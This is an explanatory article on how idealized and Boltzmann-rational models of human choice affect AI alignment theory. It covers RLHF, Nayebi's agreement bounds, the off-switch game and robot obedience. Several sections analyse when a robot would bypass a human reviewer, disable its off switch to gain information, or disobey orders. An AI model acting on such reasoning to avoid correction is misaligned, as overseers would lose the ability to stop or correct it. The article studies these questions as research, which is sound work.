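# Do idealized models of human rationality make AI alignment look easier or harder than it is?

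## The humans that alignment theory assumes, and how real people differ

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. Much of its theory is mathematical and needs a model of what people want, what they believe, and how they make choices based on both. Most authors borrow this model from economics, which typically assumes a person who knows her preferences and acts on them without error. Real people get tired, overlook things and rely on suggestions. Results that assume a perfect chooser may therefore make alignment look easier or harder than it is, and it is often unclear which.

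A programmer working with an AI agent that asks permission before each command might read every request for the first ten minutes and reject one that would wipe a database. Two hours and sixty requests later, she might approve the same command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar experiment. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers who saw it early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after fifty or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and the study cannot separate tiredness from habit. Anthropic also published the results to announce a feature that replaces this kind of review. Still, the size of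 the drop suggests that reviewers' decisions depend on more than the command in front of them.

### The ideal human

The theory's ideal human is that reviewer. Her preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes she either prefers one or is indifferent. They are also consistent, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and stable, so she gives the same answer on Friday as on Monday. She holds her beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. She then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

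Suppose a person must approve or reject an agent's command. Approving it is worth 10 to her if it does what the agent promised and −200 if it destroys data, while rejecting it is worth 0. Approval is the better choice only if she thinks the chance of destruction is below 10/210, a little under 5%. Fifty harmless commands in a row might give her a reason to expect the next one to be harmless, but that expectation should hardly count once she can see the text of an obviously destructive command.

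The theory does not require people to carry such numbers in their heads. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that economists rely on theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximizing a utility function. If the axioms hold, an observer can work backwards from choices to preferences. This is much of the theory's appeal to AI researchers, who want machines to infer people's preferences in the same way.

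Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 87% used utility maximization, openly or implicitly. That figure may overstate how often alignment research assumes ideally rational humans. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training AI on human feedback, which they note has utility maximization built in. A paper could also count towards the 87% because the AI maximizes something, regardless of how the paper models humans.

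### The Boltzmann-rational human

Few researchers take the ideal literally. The usual softening is the Boltzmann-rational human, who can choose any option but chooses better ones more often. The name comes from a distribution in statistical mechanics. If U(c) is the expected value to her of option c, she picks it with probability

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over everything she could have chosen. The rationality constant β sets how often she errs. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit she turns into the ideal human. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

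$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

At β = 1, she takes the better option 52% of the time when the gap in value is 0.1, which is close to chance, 73% when the gap is 1, and 95% when it is 3. So she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Only the product of β and the gap enters the formula, so the model can predict the same behavior from a careless person with strong preferences as from a careful person with mild ones.

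In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by some average amount. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann pattern has the greatest entropy, meaning it builds in the least further information. A larger shortfall means a lower β. The derivation supports using the formula when an analyst knows almost nothing else, but it is not evidence that people err in this way.

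*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses β for the inverse quantity, so a β of 0 in that paper corresponds to an infinite β in the formulas above.

### Where these people appear in alignment research

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement enters every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to overseeing deployed systems. Most of the relevant theory concerns three settings.

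One is reward inference, which means working out what a person wants from what she does or says. Almost any behaviour can serve as evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat even switching a robot off as a choice between the robot carrying on and the robot stopping. The most widely used version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains an AI to produce outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the one they preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons from annotators, who are paid to label data or compare AI outputs, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those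 comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The human enters at the second step, through a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

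This is the two-option Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. Fitting it converts rates of agreement into strengths of preference. If 73% of comparisons favour one answer over another, the fitted gap between their scores is about 1, and if 95% do, it is about 3. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the formula also puts every answer on a single scale, so it cannot represent an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers sometimes assume a less reliable annotator than the formula does. The 2017 paper, for example, adds a 10% chance that she answers at random, which keeps her error rate at 5% or more even when one answer is obviously better, whereas under the plain formula it approaches zero as the gap grows.

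RLHF is now only one part of this training, which Lambert says also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. Developers don't need a model of how people choose when a program can check the result, but they still need one for tone, helpfulness, harm and everything else that only people can judge.

Assistance games are more abstract models in which a human and an AI share one payoff that only the human knows, so the AI has to learn the payoff as it acts. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the human decide. They analyse the game first with a perfectly rational human and then with a Boltzmann-rational one. "Perfectly rational" can mean two things in games like this. An individually rational human picks the action that is best by her own preferences, without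 considering what the AI will learn from it. A jointly optimal human chooses her whole strategy, including what she tells the AI, to work as well as possible with the AI's strategy. She might accept a slightly worse result today to teach the AI something useful for tomorrow.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question and a person picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* in 2018. It is one approach to scalable oversight, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, define as the problem of amplifying a weak or sparse human signal until it can be used to supervise stronger systems. The ideal judge of a debate needs fewer abilities than the ideal human of economics. She may have little time and no expertise, but she must reliably recognise the better argument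 once the debaters have narrowed their dispute to something she can check.

### How real people depart from the model

Psychologists have catalogued many departures from the ideal, and four matter most for the settings above. Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number or answer they have already seen. In their workshop proposal, Voudouris and colleagues list it among the distortions that contaminate human feedback, and add that researchers have rarely applied the findings to judgements of open-ended text, which is what annotators mostly judge.

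Fatigue is a decline or shift in judgement as people do more work, and it can push their decisions in a particular direction. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* cites a study in which nurses made more conservative decisions the longer they had gone without a break. Anthropic's testers shifted the other way and let more through. If fatigue caused both shifts, its direction depends on the job.

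Inattention is the failure to take in available information. In experiments on watchkeeping, which began in the 1940s, people look or listen for rare signals for long periods and miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists have not settled on an explanation. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review three: the watchers become worse at telling signal from background, they demand stronger evidence before they report anything, or they stop attending for a while.

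Myopia means considering only the next few consequences of a choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a walker on a grid who can see only a few steps ahead. She heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a more distant one. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that she doesn't value the distant reward much more than the nearby one, when in fact she may.

For alignment, the size of an error often matters less than its pattern. Random errors are independent across people and occasions and have no preferred direction. Systematic errors recur in the same direction for the same kind of question, often in many people. If nine people each pick the better of two answers 73% of the time, and err independently, their majority vote is right about 93% of the time. If they all lean towards the worse answer, adding voters makes the wrong verdict more likely.

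The Boltzmann formula describes random errors. At any β of zero or more, it gives the better of two options at least an even chance of being chosen. Anthropic's testers, taken together, blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If blocking was the better option by their own preferences, no such β fits what they did. Perhaps it was not the better option for them, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own data at risk and may have wanted mainly to get through the task. We cannot tell which from their choices alone, and an AI that learns from choices faces the same difficulty. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) concludes from simulations of biased people that estimating β from their behaviour is useful, but that a tuned β cannot always capture a systematic bias.

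Real data often mix the two kinds. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The drop looks like growing noise, but two of the students also produced longer and longer runs of the same label, which looks more like autopilot. Fatigue is only a possible explanation, because the students' schedules drifted apart over the same weeks, and that drift predicted disagreement better than anything else the researchers measured.

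Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that for disagreement among annotators to be mostly random, the annotators must understand the question in the same way, hold stable views on it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. A choice between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one plausibly meets these conditions. By contrast, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls tasks "hard to supervise" when human judgement of correctness on them is systematically flawed, and counts many alignment research tasks among them.

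### Optimistic or pessimistic about what?

An assumption is optimistic if it leads an analysis to predict a better outcome than real people would produce, and pessimistic if the predicted outcome is worse. A common defence of assuming ideal humans is that the assumption is optimistic, so any difficulty proved for ideal humans must be at least as great for real ones (the best-case claim). On this view, an AI that cannot learn what a perfect chooser wants cannot learn what real people want either.

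The claim sounds obvious, but it leaves two things open. It does not specify what the AI knows about the person's mistakes. An AI that understands how she errs is in a very different position from one with a misspecified human model, that is, an account of how people choose that differs from how they do choose. Nor does it specify which outcome is supposed to get worse. At least five quantities are candidates, and nothing guarantees that the ideal errs in the same direction for all of them:

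- the joint payoff, or how much of what the human wants she and the AI achieve together;
- the AI's willingness to defer, for instance by leaving its off switch alone;
- what choices reveal, or how much an observer who knows how a person chooses can learn about her preferences from what she does;
- the accuracy of the learned reward, when the model of human choice behind it may be wrong;
- resistance to manipulation, or how hard it is for an AI trained to win approval to win it without deserving it.

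## When a result about ideal humans is a bound for real ones

Some theorems about ideal humans show that a method works if people are rational. In the off-switch game, for instance, a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, but few readers would think this settles what happens with a tired or distracted one. Other theorems show that a method fails, or requires a great deal of resources, even if people are rational. The best-case claim is about these theorems, which look much safer to generalize to real people.

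The reasoning is familiar from elsewhere. If a champion weightlifter can't move a piano, neither can her neighbour, because she can lift anything he can. For alignment, the same argument needs four premises:

- No method lets ideal humans and an AI get past a certain limit.
- An ideal human could do whatever a real human does, mistakes included.
- She would do it if it led to a better result on the theorem's own scale.
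- A better result on that scale is also a better result for real people.

A theorem establishes only the limit itself. The other premises depend on the model, and they can fail even when the mathematics is right.

### Nayebi's agreement bounds

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, openly relies on the best-case claim in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), which treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. The idea goes back to Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two people can't disagree if they start from the same beliefs, revise them by Bayes's rule, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates (each knows them, knows that the other knows, and so on). In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out how much two such people would have to say to each other to come close to agreeing.

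Nayebi's version has N agents, some of them people and some AIs, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states, for example the situations a chatbot might be in. Agents may be unsure which state is the real one. Each has some private information and its own prior beliefs, which may differ from everyone else's, and uses both to estimate the score. The agents then send messages and revise their estimates until, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

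$$\Pr\big(|E_i - E_k| \le \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta$$

where Eᵢ and Eₖ are the two agents' estimates, ε is the gap they tolerate, and δ caps the chance of a larger one.

Nayebi's most general result covers perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, who may communicate in any way they like. For some objectives and starting beliefs, they must still exchange on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives, N is the number of agents and ε is the tolerance. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor. If that factor is 1, the bound for ten objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 0.01 is 10 × 25 × log₂(100), or about 1,700 bits.

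Restricting how the agents communicate raises the bound. The higher bound assumes that their priors differ by at least ν, that they first reach a shared prior by a particular method, and that each bit they send shifts the odds between states by at most a fixed factor. With a further condition on how their private information fits together, the agents must exchange at least on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, which grows with the number of states.

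Agents with limited computing power do even worse. They can't calculate each other's expectations exactly, so Nayebi has them draw samples from each other's beliefs. If two agents' priors differ by a probability of only about e^(−D), they need on the order of e^D samples to find the difference, even though it barely changes either agent's average score. They need that many because this kind of protocol has to do its sampling before the agents start talking.

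| Agents | Least cost in the worst case, up to a constant | With M = 10, N = 5, ε = 0.01, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited and rational, any protocol | MN² log(1/ε) bits | about 1,700 bits |
| Unlimited and rational, restricted protocol, ν = 0.5 | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | about 4,200 bits |
| Limited, sampling each other's beliefs | M·e^D rounds of sampling | about 4.9 billion rounds |

1,700 bits is only about 200 characters of plain text, or 1,700 annotator comparisons if each conveys one bit. The bounds matter for larger problems. A situation described by twenty yes-or-no features has about a million possible states. The restricted protocol then needs about 131 million bits, and each further feature doubles that number.

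Nayebi also proves that rational agents eventually agree, after at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. He describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be enormous. In the small example, with δ at 0.05, the second term of the upper bound comes to about 300 trillion messages. The true worst-case number could lie anywhere between the bounds, so the lower bounds are poor estimates of how many messages agreement would take.

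The N² may also be an overcount. An earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025), derives it by counting log(1/ε) bits separately for each pair of agents, but in practice one message to the whole group may inform several pairs at once.

Nayebi concludes from these results that if alignment is hard even for fully rational agents with perfect communication, then settings with bounded rationality, noise or strategic misreporting "can only be harder". The paper's closing discussion uses the more cautious phrase "can exacerbate the difficulty". The 2025 version describes people who don't follow Bayes's rule as sticking to their beliefs, which would slow agreement. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi presented the claim as an operating principle: if something is already inefficient for ideal cooperative agents, "we should avoid it in practice".

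### Where the inference holds

In an assistance game, where the human and the AI share one payoff, the inference is sound. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the human's strategy be any rule that turns her preferences and everything that has happened so far into an action. That includes the rules of people who anchor, tire or overlook things. Let V(h, r) be the expected payoff when the human follows strategy h and the AI follows strategy r. Then for every h, however irrational, and every r,

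$$V(h, r) \;\le\; \max_{h',\, r'} V(h', r') = V^*$$

because (h, r) is itself one of the pairs over which the maximum runs. If even V* is too low, no real person can do better. Random mistakes don't change this, since a person who picks at random among several rules earns an average of what those rules earn.

The proof requires that the real human has no options or information that the ideal one lacks, and that the same preferences define the payoff for both. It compares only payoffs, so it doesn't show whether an irrational person needs more messages, reveals less about herself, or is easier to manipulate.

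### Which ideal human sets the limit

V* is the maximum over both strategies together, so the human who attains it is jointly optimal. An individually rational human may fall short of V*, and a less rational one can then do better.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and only she knows it. She first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot, which initially treats every value of θ as equally likely, watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

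Suppose θ is 0.49. If she is individually rational, she makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below one half, estimates it as 0.25, the average of the remaining values, and makes 90 staples. Those are worth 45.90 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each. Her total is then 51, because she gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.10 on the robot's.

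Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that in the best equilibrium of this game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). This equilibrium earns about 69.27 on average over all values of θ, compared with 69.00 when the human is individually rational and the robot expects her to be.

Suppose a careless person makes one of each unless another option is better by at least 0.1. Judged by her own turn alone, she makes a mistake at almost every θ between 0.45 and 0.55. With the same robot, she still averages about 69.27, slightly more than the individually rational human, because her mistakes fall almost exactly where one of each is the more useful signal. She gets this gain without trying to teach the robot anything, but it depends on her threshold. If the threshold were about 0.22 or higher, she would do worse than the individually rational human.

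A proof that an AI can't do well with individually rational humans therefore sets no limit on how well it can do with real ones. This matters because reward inference often assumes an individually rational human, or a Boltzmann-rational version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of ideal human in simulations of a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 random sets of preferences. The robot learned the simulated humans' preferences more accurately when they chose their route with its learning in mind than when they simply collected the most reward.

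The jointly optimal human is a demanding standard because she and the AI must coordinate their strategies perfectly before she learns her own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both sides in this way "clearly infeasible in reality". If V* is low, real people will do badly too, but we can infer little from a high V* about how well they will do.

### Agreement without correctness

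Nayebi's most general lower bound holds for every way of communicating, even when the agents choose their messages as cooperatively as a jointly optimal human would. But every agent in the model revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule or, in the limited case, approximates an agent that does.

The premise that an ideal human could do whatever a real one does fails for agreement, because agreement depends on belief. An ideal human could send any message a gullible person would send without being able to believe what that person would believe.

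If four people adopt whatever estimates one AI gives them on ten objectives, they all agree once the AI has announced ten numbers to two decimal places, at about seven bits each. This takes about 70 bits if all four hear the same announcement and 280 if the AI tells them one by one. The total doesn't depend on the number of states, so a shared announcement would still take about 70 bits with a million states, where Bayesians on the restricted protocol could have to exchange 131 million.

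These people would agree with the AI just as quickly if its numbers were wrong, so they may make alignment much worse by any measure we care about, even though they make it easier by Nayebi's.

The stubborn people in Nayebi's 2025 version can also make agreement either harder or easier. Two of them who disagree with each other will never reach agreement. But if the question is what a stubborn person herself prefers, the AI can adopt her answer, and agreement is easy again. This time it is also correct, provided she knows what she prefers.

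Ideal agents, like real ones, can agree without being correct. Suppose a reviewer knows which of two servers holds the live data, an AI knows which server its command will wipe, and neither knows the other's fact. Both put the chance of disaster at one half, so they agree before communicating, even though their combined knowledge would settle the question. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the abstract version, in which two experts each see one random bit and the answer depends on whether the bits match.

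Such cases are not inevitable. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) prove in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that two Bayesians who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling everything they know, as long as their information has diminishing returns. The two-server example violates that condition because each fact is useless without the other.

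### Guarantees and limited agents

A defender of the bounds can reply that worst-case results are about guarantees, and that a designer can't count on gullible users and shouldn't want them. A method that works for every possible person must also work for ideal Bayesians, so any lower bound for ideal Bayesians applies to it too. This argument is valid but weaker than the best-case claim, because it concerns a guarantee for every conceivable person, and a designer needs one only for the people who exist. If none of them is an unlimited Bayesian, the theorem doesn't show whether the hard cases remain once ideal agents are excluded.

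The defender can also point out that, in the same model, agents with limited computing power do worse. In Nayebi's example, two such agents share a prior, have a single objective, and need only agree to within one half, with a one-half chance of failure allowed. They would still need around 10 to the power of 10¹³ calculations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

That figure is an upper bound, though. It is enough for one particular protocol, with the added requirement that an observer can barely tell the agents from unlimited Bayesians. It doesn't show that limited agents need anywhere near that many. The e^D result is a lower bound, but only for protocols based on sampling. Both results concern people who try to reason like ideal Bayesians but lack the computing power. People who reason differently might do better or worse.

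Even in Nayebi's model, some limitations don't raise the upper bound on the number of messages. For example, the bound is the same whether agents state exact numbers or report only whether an estimate is high, medium or low.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) goes further and drops the requirement that people imitate Bayesians. In its setup, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new case each day. The model states a prediction, the doctor replies with hers, and they continue until their predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the true outcome. Each party only has to be calibrated given the other's latest prediction. For example, on the days when the model has just predicted 60% and the doctor answers 70%, the outcome must occur 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, at each round of the conversation, and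 for the model's replies to the doctor.

If both parties meet this condition over enough days, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Their final predictions are also more accurate than the ones either started with. With ε and δ both at one half, as in Nayebi's example, the limit is eight rounds. This is only loosely comparable to Nayebi's result, because Nayebi's agents have to pass for unlimited Bayesians and the doctor doesn't. Still, Aaronson proved the same rate for full Bayesians, so giving up full rationality in this way doesn't worsen the guarantee. If the doctor states only which treatment she would choose, the limit falls to 1/(εδ). With ε and δ both at 0.1, that means 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

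Calibration is still a lot to ask of people. A doctor whose estimates run too high whenever the model's do would fail the test, however careful she is otherwise. The result also depends on daily outcomes. A diagnosis can turn out right or wrong, but no daily outcome settles how much privacy is worth.

One limit holds for everyone because it assumes nothing about how a person reasons. Suppose an AI must learn the scores that someone already gives to ten objectives, each to within 0.01, and that her score on one is no guide to her scores on the others. For each objective, there are 50 possible scores far enough apart that no single guess is close enough to two of them, which makes 50¹⁰ combinations. The AI can tell these combinations apart only if it receives different information from her for each one. To guarantee success, it therefore needs at least log₂(50¹⁰), or about 56 bits, from anyone,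 and it may need many more from a confused person. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of objectives. Nayebi's advice to agree on a short list of values for AI systems therefore has some support that doesn't depend on the best-case claim, at least where an AI can't predict one value from the rest.

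## Whether an AI should defer to a person who makes mistakes

An AI that shares a person's goals might still not leave her in charge. The limit on joint payoff is the most the two could achieve together, but it doesn't determine which of them should have the final say. The standard model of that decision is the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed it in response to the familiar worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

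### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both want whatever is best for her. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can either allow the action, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

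Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Waiting has an expected value of E[π(U)U], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. Without her, the robot would act if E[U] were positive and switch itself off otherwise. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, and neither of the robot's other options does better for any value of U. So Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan gains by waiting, because waiting loses nothing if the plan is good and prevents the harm if it is bad.

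The argument works only if her decision depends on U. If she blocked actions at random with probability q, waiting would yield (1 − q)E[U], which is never more than the robot can get by itself.

The rational human gives the robot the largest possible incentive to wait, because no rule for allowing and blocking actions earns more than hers at any value of U. Assuming an ideal human therefore makes predictions about deference optimistic in this game.

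How much a person's mistakes matter depends on how uncertain the robot is about U. If it knows U exactly, any chance of a mistake is enough to make it stop deferring to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to press a stop button for a good reason, so the car shouldn't offer one.

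For cases in between, they suppose that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any smooth function f, such a distribution satisfies E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. Putting π in place of f gives the value of waiting, and subtracting what the robot could get alone leaves

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{correction})$$

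A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, she corrects the robot by blocking the action, and if μ is negative, by allowing it. The term |μ|Pr(correction) is the expected loss from her corrections if they had nothing to do with U. The derivative dπ/dU is a rough measure of her judgement, since it shows how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. The robot's uncertainty, σ², multiplies this derivative because good judgement helps more when the robot is less certain of U.

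For a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 and an action with an expected value of 1, the two terms are about 0.178 and 0.303 when σ is 1, so Δ is −0.125 and the robot acts without her. If σ is 2 and she is just as error-prone, the terms are about 0.562 and 0.352, so Δ is 0.210 and the robot waits for her decision.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Uncertainty beyond that point makes the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

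### Complacent and overcautious reviewers

A simpler example shows an important difference between kinds of mistake that is hard to see with the normal distribution. Suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.8 on average, and waiting for a rational human to decide yields 2.4. Each mistake she makes reduces the payoff by 4, whether she blocks a good action or allows a bad one. If she errs at an overall rate e, waiting yields 2.4 − 4e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below 0.4.

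A complacent reviewer who never presses the switch errs only when the action is bad, which is 40% of the time. Waiting for her yields 0.8, the same as bypassing her. If she blocks even a few bad actions and no good ones, waiting is strictly better for the robot. This would also be true of Anthropic's testers, who blocked a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, if they allowed every good action.

Suppose an overcautious reviewer blocks every bad action and three quarters of the good ones. Waiting for her would prevent all harm, but the robot bypasses her because waiting yields only 0.6, less than acting without her. It would wait if she blocked less than two thirds of the good actions.

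| Reviewer | Average payoff from waiting | Robot's best move | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2.40 | wait | 0% |
| Blocks 13.6% of bad actions, no good ones | 1.02 | wait | 86% |
| Never blocks anything | 0.80 | wait or act | 100% |
| Blocks all bad actions, 75% of good ones | 0.60 | act | 100% |
| Blocks half of all actions at random | 0.40 | act | 100% |

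An AI's willingness to defer therefore does not guarantee protection from harm. A test showing that an AI always submits its plans for approval is weak evidence that the approval prevents harm.

The pattern also depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome is −40 instead of −4, acting alone has an expected value of −13.6, so without a reviewer the robot would switch itself off. Waiting for the overcautious reviewer still yields 0.6, so she is now worth waiting for. Waiting for the complacent one yields −13.6, so the robot drops the plan without asking her. Complacency is thus most dangerous when the possible harm is too small to make the action look bad on average.

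### What the robot believes about her mistakes

So far the robot has known exactly how often the reviewer errs. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that its decision depends on just five numbers, all of them its own beliefs: the chance p that the action is good, its average gain G if good and average loss L if bad, and her error rate for each kind of action. Let k be the share of good actions she blocks and m the share of bad ones she allows. Waiting yields

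$$p(1-k)G - (1-p)mL$$

Deferring to the person is better than acting if (1 − p)(1 − m)L is greater than pkG, meaning the harm she prevents outweighs the good she blocks. This holds for any distribution of U and any pattern of mistakes, not just for the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula.

The robot decides whether to wait for her based only on its beliefs about her error rates, though her real error rates determine what happens if it waits. Suppose she never errs, but the robot believes that she blocks three quarters of good actions. In the example with ±4, it acts without her and gets 0.8 instead of the 2.4 it would have got by waiting. If she really does block that many but the robot believes she never errs, it waits and gets 0.6 instead of the 0.8 it would have got by acting, but no harmful action goes through.

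Treating people as perfect seems the safer error here only because the reviewer is overcautious. If she approves everything and the bad outcome is −40, a robot that trusts her completely loses 13.6 on average by asking, when it could have switched itself off. An AI that assumes people are ideal will always defer in this game, and whether that is wise depends on which mistakes people actually make.

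A robot can also be wrong about how much it knows. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a stage in which the robot learns a person's preferences from comparisons she makes between options. She makes some mistakes because she can't reliably tell similar options apart. The robot then proposes an alternative to her current choice. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. With the same evidence, robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they could only approximate that uncertainty.

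Benavoli and colleagues also consider cases where asking the human is a burden. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it expects to learn nothing from the answer. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the burden. That burden is significant for a programmer who faces sixty permission prompts in two hours.

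Better human judgement wouldn't guarantee deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human in their game is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty in the robot and a sufficiently rational human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the result assumes an AI that is already trying to maximize a human's utility, and that nobody knows how to build one reliably.

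### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In the off-switch game, the robot gets one decision from the human. Over many decisions, a robot can learn what she wants from her orders, including the mistaken ones. Suppose she wants tea every morning but says "coffee" by mistake one day in five. An obedient robot brings the right drink 80% of the time. A robot that knows how often she misspeaks can work out after a few weeks that she wants tea, and bring it every day.

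*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version. In each round, a person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The paper proves that a robot never does worse on average than an obedient one if it averages over the possible weights, given all her orders so far, and picks the best action. The two robots behave identically if and only if she is perfectly rational, so an AI again has the most reason to obey an ideal human.

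In simulations by Milli and colleagues, people who made more mistakes eventually gained more from having a disobedient robot, although the gain took longer to arrive because each order carried less information. They measured the gain against what obedience would have earned, and obeying a careless person earns little, so a larger gain doesn't mean that careless people end up better off than careful ones. If the robot's model is right, it eventually chooses the best action for either of them. Mistakes delay this but don't prevent it. They also make the robot less obedient, since its obedience falls to the rate at which the person orders the best action.

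All this changes if the robot's model is wrong, though some errors matter more than others. A wrong value of β doesn't affect the behavior of a robot that uses the weights under which her orders are most probable. Only the product of β and value enters the Boltzmann formula, so a robot that assumes half the true β infers weights twice as large, which doesn't change which action is best. A wrong β can change what a fully Bayesian robot does, because β also determines how far her orders can shift its initial beliefs.

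Missing features are a more serious problem. If the tea drinker really wants coffee when she has slept badly, but the robot doesn't track her sleep, it will treat her coffee orders as slips and bring her tea. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward models that are too complex rather than too simple.

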